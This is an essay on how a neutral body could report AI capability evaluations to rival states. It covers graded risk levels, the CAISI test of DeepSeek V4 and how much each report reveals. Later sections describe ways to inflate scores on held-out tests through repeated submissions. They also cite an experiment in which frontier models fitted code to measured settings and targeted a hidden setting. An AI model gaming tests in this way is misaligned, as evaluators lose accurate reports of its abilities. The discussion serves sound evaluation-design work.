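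OpenAI attributes the change to more evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. The testers therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer, and combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account.

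This is strong evidence of dangerous ability, but it does not quite match the written criterion, which requires exploits in "many" critical systems. The published expert demonstrations cover a browser and an operating system. OpenAI's summary of the finding also describes Astra as working "without a person guiding each step", which is looser than "without human intervention". The company may have further evidence, and the finding may well be right. But someone had to judge that a few demonstrations stood for many systems, and a rival state could dispute that judgement while accepting all the test results.

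A level announced as a precaution is harder still to interpret. Suppose that unnecessary precautions would cost a developer C, and that treating a Critical model as High would cost H. If p is the probability that the model is Critical, precautions are worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + H).

If missing a real danger would be nine times as bad as taking needless precautions, the developer should act once the probability of danger exceeds 10%. If it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. Developers can therefore assign the same precautionary level at very different probabilities, and a more cautious developer's model may look more dangerous when it is not.

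A state told that a developer "cannot rule out Critical" should no longer assume that the model is at the lower level, but it should not conclude that the model is probably Critical. The announcement justifies small steps that are easy to reverse, such as preparing to repair software quickly and asking when the next tests will finish, but it is a poor basis for sanctions. If a treaty penalised provisional and confirmed levels alike, developers would have good reason to stop announcing provisional ones.

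A document's own summary can omit the qualification. OpenAI states in the system card's summary that Astra "reaches" High in biology and chemistry, but in the detailed discussion it treats Astra as High "precautionarily" and adds that laboratory studies may change the conclusion. A state that received only the summary would mistake the precautionary rating for a finding that Astra had reached that level.

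### Ability, remaining risk and confidence

A single level can combine what a model can do, how much risk remains after safeguards, and how sure the assessors are. OpenAI's levels grade ability, and the company assesses the remaining risk in a separate Safeguards Report, which lists the ways harm could occur and the evidence that the safeguards work. It was therefore consistent for OpenAI to call Astra Critical on 1 September and also claim that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release.

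News reports often blur the difference between a model's capability and the risk it poses. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) described Astra as a "critical" cybersecurity risk. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) went further in its headline, which presented a planning assumption about capability as a probable risk. The article quotes OpenAI as saying it was planning "as though each new model could reach 'high' levels of cybersecurity capability".

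Set out separately, OpenAI's 2026 ratings look like this:

| Rating | Ability | Remaining risk | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, cyber, 7 August | Possibly Critical | Safeguards still under test | Preliminary results |
| Astra, cyber, 1 September | Critical | Low enough for release, in OpenAI's view | Further tests and expert assessments |
| Astra, biology and chemistry, 3 September | Treated as High | High-level safeguards in place | Precautionary |
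| GPT-6 Cyber, 5 November | Critical | Access for a few vetted customers only | Hundreds of newly found flaws in widely used software |

The last row comes from CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, a report on a model built to find and exploit security flaws. GPT-6 Cyber and Astra have the same level but very different groups of users, so readers can't tell from the level alone which poses more danger to other states.

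Remaining risk also changes faster than ability. A thief who copied Astra's weights would get a model with the same abilities but without OpenAI's monitoring or limits on access. A state worried about theft therefore needs the ability level, while one worried about ordinary customers needs to know about the safeguards. OpenAI's own decisions depend on both, so an ability scale alone would not explain them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company weighs the combined protections against a model's capabilities and access at each stage, and that it has held back GPT-6.1 Astra while it works to meet its safety standards.

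The standard for remaining risk is also vaguer than the criteria for ability. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls OpenAI's safeguards standard "super vague", because "sufficiently minimizing" the risk would be the right requirement at any dangerous level of ability. A state that reads this phrase cannot tell whether the company accepts a one in a thousand chance of severe harm or one in ten million.

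Graded levels can also describe how much confidence an audit supports. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for outside audits of developers' safety and security, based on how much an auditor could verify and how much they took on trust. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, they get more confidential information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. At AAL-4, they can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They do not consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 feasible yet.

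For a testing body, the main attraction is that "Critical, AAL-1" and "Critical, AAL-2" would be visibly different findings. States could tell from the label when an assessment relied on scores from the developer, as METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol did. Rival states would probably want AAL-4, because they fear deception most, but nobody can provide it yet.

However, an assurance level does not measure statistical uncertainty. Auditors with full access to a company could still run a test with too few tasks and get an interval that spans two risk levels. A graded report would need to state both the statistical uncertainty and the assurance level, for example "High, possibly Critical, AAL-2".

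Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings to expire when those assumptions no longer hold. This suits findings about the risk that remains after safeguards particularly well, because a developer can change the safeguards the day after an audit.

### Whether grades are a sound middle course

The first argument for graded levels is that they give early warning, and Astra's dates support it. OpenAI announced on 7 August that the model might be Critical, confirmed this on 1 September and released the model on 3 September, so other governments had nearly four weeks to prepare. They would have had two days if OpenAI had reported only a confirmed crossing of the Critical threshold. The High level gave a longer but less specific warning, since OpenAI had released its first model treated as High in cybersecurity in February.

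Grades also allow responses proportionate to the risk. Under OpenAI's framework, a High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical one needs them during development too. But setting a response in advance does not guarantee that it will happen. The 2025 framework says OpenAI should halt further development of a Critical cyber model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. In August 2026, while the level was still in doubt, the company paused the work that fell short of its new controls and let some other work continue. States would need to agree on how to respond to provisional levels as well as confirmed ones.

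More levels also mean more disputes, because a four-level scale has three thresholds. If the earlier test of 100 independent tasks had boundaries at 30% and 70% as well as 50%, with the same 5% limit on errors at each, a model would clearly be in the lowest level with 22 successes or fewer and in the highest with 78 or more. It would clearly be in the second level only with 39, 40 or 41 successes, and in the third only with 59, 60 or 61. The other 49 possible scores would be too close to a boundary for a clear grade. Even a model with a true success rate of 40%, the middle of the second level, would get a clear grade only about one time in four.

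The body could still report "level 1 or 2", which rules out the upper levels and may be enough for many purposes. To justify reporting a single level in most cases, it would have to write many more tasks. A scale with many fine steps would therefore imply more precision than the tests provide.

Written criteria bring further disputes. Anthropic (2026) had to clarify its threshold for AI research, which described AI that compresses two years of progress into one. Readers had found that this could refer to overall AI progress or to researchers' productivity, and Anthropic meant overall progress. In February it had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below an earlier version of this threshold, but it admitted that ruling out that the model had reached it required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A neutral body will have difficulty persuading a rival state that its decision is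 objective if a developer with full access to its own model finds the decision subjective.

Additional levels might help where criteria are hardest to test. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk* argues that gaps in measurement bias assessors towards a verdict of "not crossed", and recommends intermediate warning levels. Its main example is Anthropic's finding that its Claude Mythos and Fable 5 models met CB-1 but not CB-2. The company introduced protections for both levels anyway. A warning level would make that caution visible to other states, but it would need its own criterion, and "approaching CB-2" is even harder to define than CB-2.

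A short scale is therefore the better choice for states, with a different agreed response at each step and a separate statement of confidence. The heaviest obligation should depend on a single threshold with a decision rule fixed in advance, and the lower steps should serve as warnings.

Each grade should also be reported with the version of the scale used. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, the fifth version in less than five months, and one of those revisions rewrote CB-2. If a model's level fell between two reports that omitted the version, the recipient state could not tell whether the model had changed or only the criterion.

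## Full technical reports

A state that receives only a verdict or a graded level has nothing to examine if it doubts the result, so it can only accept or reject it. A full technical report lets the state look for mistakes, but whether it can find them depends on what the testers wrote down.

### What a usable report contains

Several groups have tried to define the minimum a report should contain. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department (ISED), the country's AI safety institute asks evaluators to state a test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the limits and uncertainty of the result, and any conflicts of interest. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), turns similar demands into a checklist of 28 criteria for tests of chemical and biological ability, based on consultation with 23 experts from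 governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. *Best Practice*, the guidance that the testing institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science agreed in July 2026, mostly covers what evaluators should do and record earlier, while a test is running.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has a reporting template. ISED cites it as a sign of where practice is heading, but warns that overly rigid forms encourage gaming. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide that devotes one of its three parts to analysing and reporting results.

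Together, these documents suggest a list like this:

| Item | What the report should state | What a reader can then detect |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The ability and threat in question, and which scores would count as evidence either way | A test of the wrong ability, or a threshold chosen after the results came in |
| Model and settings | Exact version, who ran it, reasoning effort, safeguards on or off | A weaker version than the released one, or a low score caused by refusals |
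| Task design | Number and format of tasks, an example, how graders marked the answers | Too few tasks, tasks that are too easy, a biased grader |
| Elicitation | Tools, budget, number of attempts, settings tried and dropped | Too little effort, or tuning on the same tasks that produced the final score |
| Scores | Averages with intervals, number of runs, results under other conditions | A difference that could be chance |
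| Limits | Cheating, signs that the model recognised a test, differences from real use | Conclusions that go beyond the data |
| Conflicts of interest | The testers' ties to the developer and their stake in the result | A reason to ask for a second opinion |

In a sample answer for the first item, McCaslin and colleagues imagine testers who register a 60% threshold with an outside party before the test, so that readers can check that nobody changed it later to clear the model. Science undergraduates score 60%, so a model that scores below that almost certainly lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score would be only weak evidence that it has them, because the test is easier than real laboratory work.

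The model's name alone does not identify what the testers ran, because providers can serve the same model with different context lengths or with compressed weights that make it less capable. The network's guidance therefore advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and to investigate large gaps. McCaslin and colleagues would ideally test the model both with and without its safeguards.

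How answers are marked matters more when results are shared between rival states than when they are used at home. Many tests use a second AI model to mark long answers, and McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which such graders recognised answers from their own model family and scored them more favourably. If the testing body used an American model to grade American and Chinese ones, China would want to know that, and how closely the grader agreed with human experts.

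Records of elicitation help a reader spot an error that the network's guidance counts among the most common and consequential. Testers who adjust prompts and tools until the score rises should not report the score from the tasks they used for adjustment. As a starting point, the guidance suggests two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% of the set for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the final result. That is expensive for a small test. In the invented cyber test, it would leave only 8 to 12 of the 40 networks for the final score. With 10 networks and the same spread of success rates, the standard error becomes

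0.38 / √10 ≈ 0.12,

twice the earlier figure, and the 95% interval extends about 24 points either way. A body that reports a score on all 40 networks must have tuned on other tasks, done no tuning, or broken the rule. Only the elicitation record shows which.

ISED wants intervals in almost every report. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so a competitor with 87 correct answers may be no better. The interval itself depends on assumptions, which is why the invented 56% score had two different intervals. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a statistical guide, warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks can rely on implicit assumptions and fail to measure uncertainty accurately.

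Conflicts of interest are easy to disclose, but *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit them, along with the auditors' backgrounds and the type of access they had to the model.

McCaslin and colleagues give a report one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for partial compliance. They score only the reporting, so a report on a badly flawed test can get full marks if it lets readers see the flaws, and the score does not measure whether the model is safe. Developers could probably raise their scores without running new experiments. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with the checklist and found that each gave useful details that the others lacked.

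The network's guidance also leaves gaps. It covers automated tests but not the interpretation of results, and it excludes uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with a model's help than without it. On 24 November, NIST asked for comments on a separate American draft guide to uplift studies (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). The draft came from CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

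### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The United States has already published a technical report on a rival's model. In April 2026, CAISI tested V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, released on 1 May, called V4 the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested and put it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own report, using tests DeepSeek chose, showed V4 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's tests, V4 performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

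CAISI used nine tests in five fields. The last column is the difference between the two scores, in percentage points:

| Field | Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 | V4's gap to GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 39 |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% | 7 |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 34 |
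| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 5 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% | 6 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held out) | 79% | 63% | 46% | 33 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% | 3 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% | 0 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% | 3 |

To combine the results, CAISI adapted item response theory, a method developed for marking school and university exams. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

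p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to the results and expressed ability on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 ± 28, Opus 4.6 scored 999 ± 27 and V4 scored 800 ± 28. The gap of 460 points between V4 and GPT-5.5 multiplies the odds by

3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5.

GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller American model, scored 749 ± 46, close to V4's score. If the errors are independent, the 51-point difference has a margin of error of about 54 points, so the two models may be equally capable.

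The eight-month figure comes from a chart of model ability against release date, which CAISI built from 35 models and 16 benchmarks. CAISI fitted trend lines to the leading American and Chinese models and found that the American line tended to be roughly eight months ahead. NIST gives an interval for each model's ability but not for the eight-month lead, the number most readers will remember.

A single scale of ability also hides V4's strengths. V4 outscored Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests (FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests), although its overall score was 199 points lower. The overall score can't show this because its formula implies that a model with higher ability is more likely to succeed at every task. Some of V4's leads are small enough to be due to chance, but a state that cares about scientific ability would want to see them.

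### Where the eight months come from

V4 was close to GPT-5.5 on six tests and far behind it on the other three. NIST describes two of those three, PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set, as held out and uncontaminated. A government that sided with DeepSeek could complain that the American conclusion depends on tests nobody in China can inspect.

The complaint is only partly right, because the widest gap was on the cyber test, which CAISI does not count among the held-out ones. CAISI built that test from 285 challenges on a platform developed by Arizona State University. But the choice of tests did affect the result. CAISI gave each field equal weight, and the cyber and reasoning fields each contained one test. In a simple average with those weights, V4 trails GPT-5.5 by 20 points, and the three tests with wide gaps account for nearly 18 of them. If each of the nine tests counts equally, the average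 gap falls to 14 points. On the other six tests alone, it is about 4. These averages are cruder than CAISI's method and can't be converted into months.

NIST's figures have at least two possible explanations, and both may be true. V4's training data may have included public test questions or close copies of them, in which case the held-out tests are the better guide. The public tests may also be too easy to separate the models. All four models in NIST's table scored at least 90% on every mathematics test, so there could be no wide gap between them on those tests, whether or not the questions were secret.

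Another possibility is that CAISI's test set-up suited American models better. CAISI ran the software and cyber tasks with a standard agent, a program that lets a model use tools over many steps, and gave every model the same token budgets. To rule out configuration errors, it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, but that test consists of science questions and is weak evidence of how well V4 worked with the agent. The gap was only 7 points on SWE-Bench Verified, where CAISI used the same agent, which suggests the set-up was not the main cause, unless contamination had raised V4's score.

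NIST says that CAISI committed to the set of tests beforehand and did not select them based on results. This answers the charge that CAISI dropped tests on which V4 did well, but not the suspicion that it chose tests on which American models were already known to be strong. NIST also names no outside party that holds a record of the commitment.

CAISI's position gives a Chinese reader further reason for suspicion. According to a NIST presentation (2026), the American government's AI Action Plan calls for research on Chinese frontier models and, "as appropriate", published evaluations of them, while CAISI's agreements with developers provide for confidential sharing of results. In February, NIST (2026) wrote that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the international network of testing institutes. OpenAI made the highest-scoring model and also developed FrontierScience,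 one of the nine tests.

None of this shows that the figures are wrong. One result even favours DeepSeek, since V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven tests that CAISI compared. NIST's earlier *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* had found DeepSeek's models behind American ones on both cost and performance. But NIST's page on V4 omits the statement of CAISI's interests that ISED's list would require, and it includes no reply from DeepSeek or the Chinese government. A neutral testing body should publish the tested state's comments alongside its findings.

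### What others can repeat

DeepSeek published V4's weights, so any laboratory with enough hardware can run the model. NIST describes the processors, agent and token budgets that CAISI used, and says CAISI followed DeepSeek's recommended settings. A Chinese laboratory could therefore repeat the public tests and check the scores. It could also build a similar cyber test from the same platform, although NIST's page does not list the 285 challenges.

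An outside laboratory could not repeat PortBench without CAISI's help, or the ARC-AGI-2 test without help from the ARC Prize Foundation, which owns the tasks. It can therefore check most of the results on which V4 and the American models were close, but few of those that put V4 eight months behind. It could check even less for a model with secret weights.

ISED proposes that evaluators publish part of a test, keep the rest secret and compare a model's scores on the two parts, which would help with this kind of dispute. If V4 had scored 74% on the published part and 50% on a secret part of equal difficulty, that would be good evidence of contamination. Equal scores would suggest that secrecy had little to do with the result, and other laboratories could repeat the published part. The method needs a large secret part, because developers can use the published tasks to generate similar ones for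 training.

### Evidence without a conclusion

A testing body could also send states the evidence and let them draw their own conclusions. The organisation preparing for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty works this way. The treaty has never entered into force, but the organisation runs an International Data Centre in Vienna. The centre collects readings from stations around the world that record seismic waves, sound in the oceans, low-frequency sound in the air and traces of radioactive material.

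Under the treaty's protocol, the centre gives states access to the raw data, lists of detected signals, and bulletins that estimate where and when each event happened. It also screens out events that appear to be earthquakes or to have other non-nuclear causes. The states make the final judgement about the nature of an event, including whether it was a nuclear test.

An AI testing body that issued full technical reports would send states the score for each task, with uncertainty intervals, test settings and edited transcripts, but would not say whether the results were above or below a danger threshold. A government could not then accuse it of issuing a political verdict, and states that define danger differently could use the same report.

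The body would still make many judgements before it sent anything. An AI test produces data only on the tasks the testers chose, with the tools and budget they allowed, whereas a seismic station records whatever shakes the ground. Even if CAISI had left the phrase "eight months" out of its report, its choice of tests would have influenced readers just as much. States can also check the centre's seismic data against their own instruments, but they have no independent data on a closed model that only the testing body has examined.

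Many states lack the specialists to interpret a full technical report. A government without nuclear monitoring experts will probably ask an ally what a bulletin means, and a government without AI evaluators would do the same with a table of scores. If one group of states follows Washington's interpretation and another follows Beijing's, both groups still depend on a major power to tell them what the results mean, even though a neutral body supplied the data.

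The treaty's protocol offers two partial remedies. The centre helps states develop the ability to analyse the data themselves. On request, it must also apply a state's own screening criteria to the centre's standard products and return the results free of charge. An AI testing body could adopt the second idea almost unchanged. A state would submit its own threshold, for example 40% on the simulated networks instead of 50%, and the body would report whether the model met it. The state would need to decide what level of performance worried it but would not need statisticians. The body would have to limit the number of requests, because a state that kept changing its threshold could work out the score.

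### Is the detail worth it?

The best reason to send full reports is that readers can find mistakes and omissions. For example, NIST's page on V4 reports that CAISI estimated the cyber score from only part of the test, but does not give the size of that part. It also does not explain how CAISI reconciled PortBench's continuous scores with a statistical model that treats each answer as either correct or incorrect. A state told only that V4 was "eight months behind" would not have known to ask about either omission. CAISI may have good explanations, and NIST promised a fuller account of the method.

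Detail also allows states to apply their own thresholds. A government concerned about hacking can look only at the cyber test. GPT-5.5 scores above a 50% threshold, while Opus 4.6 and V4 score below it. All three score above 30%, but V4 by only 2 points. If CAISI had run all 285 challenges once and they were independent, V4's margin of error would have been about 5 points, and a score estimated from a subset is less certain still. NIST gives intervals for overall ability but not for single tests, so the government could not be sure that V4's true score exceeds 30%.

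The strongest objection to full reports is that some of the detail is hazardous. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers withhold such details from the public and show them to an independent party, such as a government testing institute, which then vouches for them. This can work within one country or among allies. Between rivals, the testing body is itself the independent party, so the recipient state would have to trust it about the evidence it had withheld. The body can reduce this problem, but not remove it, by explaining how it built and validated a secret dataset, possibly with synthetic examples, as ISED recommends. ISED also proposes different amounts of detail for the public, trusted governments and developers, though a rival government does not fit easily into any of those groups.

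Selective quotation is harder to prevent. An American official could quote NIST as saying that V4 is eight months behind, while a Chinese official could point out that it beat Claude Opus 4.6 in mathematics and cost less than a comparable American model. Both statements would be accurate and come from the same page, so the testing body would have no error to correct. A short summary, agreed in advance and including the intervals and main limits, would at least make such omissions easy to spot.

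A more detailed report is also most useful to the states that already have the most expertise. Standard forms can narrow the gap somewhat. In a draft on AI documentation, NIST reports that many stakeholders, especially in industry, expect standardisation to reduce the expertise needed to read and write such documents. But a small country's ministry would still need someone who can judge whether 40 simulated networks resemble the ones its hospitals and banks use.

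## How much each kind of report reveals

The detail that makes a full technical report useful also reveals more than a pass/fail verdict or a graded level does. Part of that difference can be quantified.

### Counting the bits

One *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A verdict of "above" or "below" therefore carries at most one bit, and a scale with k levels carries at most log₂ k bits. For five levels the maximum is 2.3 bits, and doubling the scale to ten levels raises the maximum by one bit.

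The ceiling is an average, which a report reaches only if the reader considers every outcome equally likely. If a rival already thinks it 90% likely that a model is above the threshold, the average falls to

0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits.

The expected "above" would give that rival only 0.15 bits, while a surprising "below" would give it 3.3.

When a test has a third verdict, "inconclusive", that verdict can reveal the most even though it sounds the least informative. In the earlier test of 100 independent tasks, "below" and "above" each leave 42 possible scores, but "inconclusive" leaves only the 17 scores from 42 to 58. A tested state that wants to hide how far ahead it is may dislike this verdict more than the other two.

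A technical report has no such ceiling, because the testing body can always add detail. In the invented cyber test, the overall score from 400 runs can take 401 values, which is 8.6 bits. A table of successes out of ten on each of the 40 networks holds up to

40 × log₂ 11 ≈ 138 bits.

If each transcript is 50 kilobytes long, the full set comes to 160 million bits. Much of that is repetition, but a rival could still study it for years or use it to train its own model.

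### Bits and harm

The number of bits in a report limits how much a reader can learn from it, but the harm depends on what the reader does with that information. Suppose states set a threshold at the ability to disable a hardened military network. A verdict of "above" could lead a rival to disconnect its systems, speed up its own programme or try to steal the model's weights. A verdict of "below" could also do damage by showing the rival that it has time. Several pages of mathematics scores contain far more bits but would probably cause no such harm.

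Chemical weapons inspections have a marking that carries this kind of weight. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who check chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, can record an "uncertainty" if a plant lacks the records to account for its chemicals or refuses sufficient access. The cause may be only poor bookkeeping. But according to the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), these markings are very rare and get a high profile because they suggest to every member state that the inspected country is breaking the treaty.

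A testing body therefore has to assess what a report reveals about a model's design separately from the political and military harm it could do. The bit count limits what a rival's engineers could extract from the report, so a low count protects the design well. To judge the political and military harm, the body has to ask what each reader would do differently after reading the result.

### How small disclosures add up

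If states can submit their own thresholds one after another, they can find the score by halving the range each time. Here is how five error-free verdicts would locate the invented model's 56%:

| Threshold | Verdict | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Above | 50 to 100 |
| 75 | Below | 50 to 75 |
| 62.5 | Below | 50 to 62.5 |
| 56.25 | Below | 50 to 56.25 |
| 53.125 | Above | 53.125 to 56.25 |

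After n verdicts, the range of possible scores is 100 / 2ⁿ points wide. Five verdicts leave a range of 100 / 32 ≈ 3.1 points, and seven leave less than one point. The model's true ability is less certain than its score, and more questions about the same runs can't reduce that uncertainty.

Fixed thresholds prevent the search. If the treaty sets five evenly spaced thresholds for everyone, they divide the scale into six ranges of about 17 points. The full set of verdicts then carries at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits, no matter how many states ask or how often. If states can choose their own thresholds, the body has to limit the total number of queries about each model. A limit of one query per state would fail, because five friendly governments could take turns and share the answers.

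Dates add information that no single verdict contains. Suppose a developer's models improve steadily, and the body reports whether the latest one has passed 40% and 60%. If one report finds the model below a threshold and the next finds it above, the crossing happened between the two. Dividing the 20 points by the shortest and longest possible times between the crossings gives a range for the rate of progress:

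| Reports | Crosses 40% in months | Crosses 60% in months | Time between | Points per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 5 to 6 | 13 to 14 | 7 to 9 months | 2.2 to 2.9 |
| Quarterly | 3 to 6 | 12 to 15 | 6 to 12 months | 1.7 to 3.3 |
| Yearly | 0 to 12 | 12 to 24 | 0 to 24 months | 0.8 or more |

The same method works between countries. If reports are quarterly, and one state's model crosses a threshold in the March report and a rival's crosses it in the December report, the lead is between six and twelve months. A similar calculation from OpenAI's public levels shows that about seven months passed between its first model treated as High in cybersecurity and its first Critical one.

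Set reporting dates make this picture less clear and hide when a developer finished a new model, which the arrival of a report could otherwise reveal. But they also delay warnings, since a model that crosses a dangerous threshold the day after a quarterly report would go unreported for three months. A sensible compromise is to report a crossing of the highest threshold immediately and hold all other results until the set dates. The tested state would then lose some secrecy only when other states most need a warning.

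### What repeated results reveal about the tests

Results also leak information about held-out tasks, even if nobody outside the testing body reads the tasks. The tested state receives the report on its own model, so the model's developer, who usually wants a low score, can modify the model, resubmit it and see how the result changes.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies this problem in machine learning competitions, where teams submit answers repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. It describes an attack that requires no skill. A participant answers a long yes-or-no test at random many times and keeps every answer sheet that scores at least half. The participant then gives each question the answer that most of the kept sheets gave. Each kept sheet agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages.

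For k submissions on n questions, the false gain grows in proportion to √(k/n). With as many submissions as questions, the final sheet would score about 71% on the test and 50% on new questions. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 answers, of which 4,000 counted towards the leaderboard. The final sheet got a strongly inflated score on the leaderboard but did no better than chance on the other 8,000 answers.

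Their remedy, the Ladder, releases a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the participant sees the old best score again. The proof depends on counting what the participant can learn. Scores run from 0 to 1, so with a margin of η there can be only about 1/η improvements. A record of when each improvement came and what the new score was describes everything the participant has seen, and takes at most about

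(1/η + 2) × log₂(4k/η) bits.

That leaves relatively few possible histories, which could have led the participant to relatively few sets of answers. A large enough test measures all of them accurately. With a suitable margin, the worst error grows roughly with the cube root of log(k)/n, where k is the number of submissions and n is the size of the test. Raising the number of submissions from 100 to 10,000 multiplies this bound by about 1.3, while on a large test the false gain from exact scores grows tenfold. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) later improved the bound with a randomised version.

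The Ladder did little to reduce the rankings' usefulness when Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating competition. The order hardly changed, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

These results favour verdicts over exact scores, but keeping the answer short does not by itself protect the tasks. The random-answer attack uses only whether each sheet scored at least half, which is what a pass/fail verdict with a 50% threshold reveals. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) proves that a developer who learns only which of two versions scored better can still inflate the score. The Ladder works because an unsuccessful submission gives the developer no new score.

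A testing body could apply the same idea by telling a developer only "not cleared" until a version falls below the guard band, and then stopping. Twenty attempts have 21 possible outcomes (clearance on one of the attempts, or never), so the reports would reveal at most 4.4 bits. Twenty exact scores on a 100-task test could reveal 133 bits. The body would still need to limit attempts, because a model at the threshold with a 4.4% chance of false clearance on each independent attempt has a 59% chance of passing at least once in twenty.

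The body would also have to count attempts by related developers together. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. A state with three cooperating laboratories could use them as three accounts.

More detailed results weaken the Ladder's protection. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) considers tests that report several criteria, such as separate scores for mathematics and programming. A model can then set a record under many different weightings of the criteria, so the Ladder can release new information more often. The test size needed grows only with log k if the number of criteria is fixed, but rises to the order of √k if the number of criteria grows in line with log k.

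They also attacked four real benchmarks for language models. Each submitted program sent every question to one of two existing models, chosen at random, and the attacker combined the most promising programs by majority vote. In one version, the attacker saw a program's overall score only if that score set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw a program's score on each task unless an earlier program had matched or beaten it on every task. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the attacker's program ranked first on the test but not on fresh questions in 49% of trials with overall scores and 95% of trials with task scores.

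The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, far more than any testing body would accept, and Allouah and Duchi do not settle how often the problem arises in ordinary development. But tests of dangerous abilities are often small. On a yes-or-no test of 100 questions, the best of ten random answer sheets would score about 58% by luck. That is 8 points above the average for guessing, nearly as large as the 9-point guard band in the earlier example.

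Developers may also fit their models to a test without intending to. In Gallego's experiment, three frontier models wrote programs for graphics processors, and an automatic loop kept each new version that ran faster on the measured settings. Nobody asked the models to cheat, but of 53 final programs that had become faster, 16 showed no comparable gain on a hidden setting that the loop had never measured. One program ran eight times as fast as the original on the measured settings and 10% slower on the hidden one. Two of the 16 cases were harmless, because the program already ran close to the hardware's limit on the hidden setting.

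Describing the hidden part of a test can be enough to compromise it. Three of Gallego's task instructions named the hidden setting by mistake, and some models wrote special code for it. When he removed the description and repeated the runs, the special code disappeared. In one case, the program's speed on the hidden setting fell from more than twice the original speed to about two-thirds of the original. A technical report that describes its secret tasks "in general terms" therefore has to keep the description very general.

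### Restricted output in chemical inspections

OPCW inspectors have long used instruments that can hide part of what they measure. They test samples with a machine that separates the substances and records a pattern that identifies each one. While the treaty was being prepared, inspectors could find a banned chemical only by examining the full data file, which would also have shown them a company's other ingredients. NIST, whose scientists developed a solution, says this risk to business secrets was a critical issue for the United States and many other countries.

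The NIST software compares each fingerprint with a library of chemical weapons and their ingredients, and reports only the matches. *Chemical Analysis in Verification*, a presentation by two OPCW scientists (Forman and Gregg, 2014), describes how the software can block access to data unrelated to the treaty. In this restricted mode, inspectors cannot compare a sample with the large commercial libraries they would otherwise use.

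Companies have further protection. In Britain, the plant and the national authority check the draft report for errors and sensitive business information, and officials make sure the inspectors' hard drives have been wiped before the team leaves.

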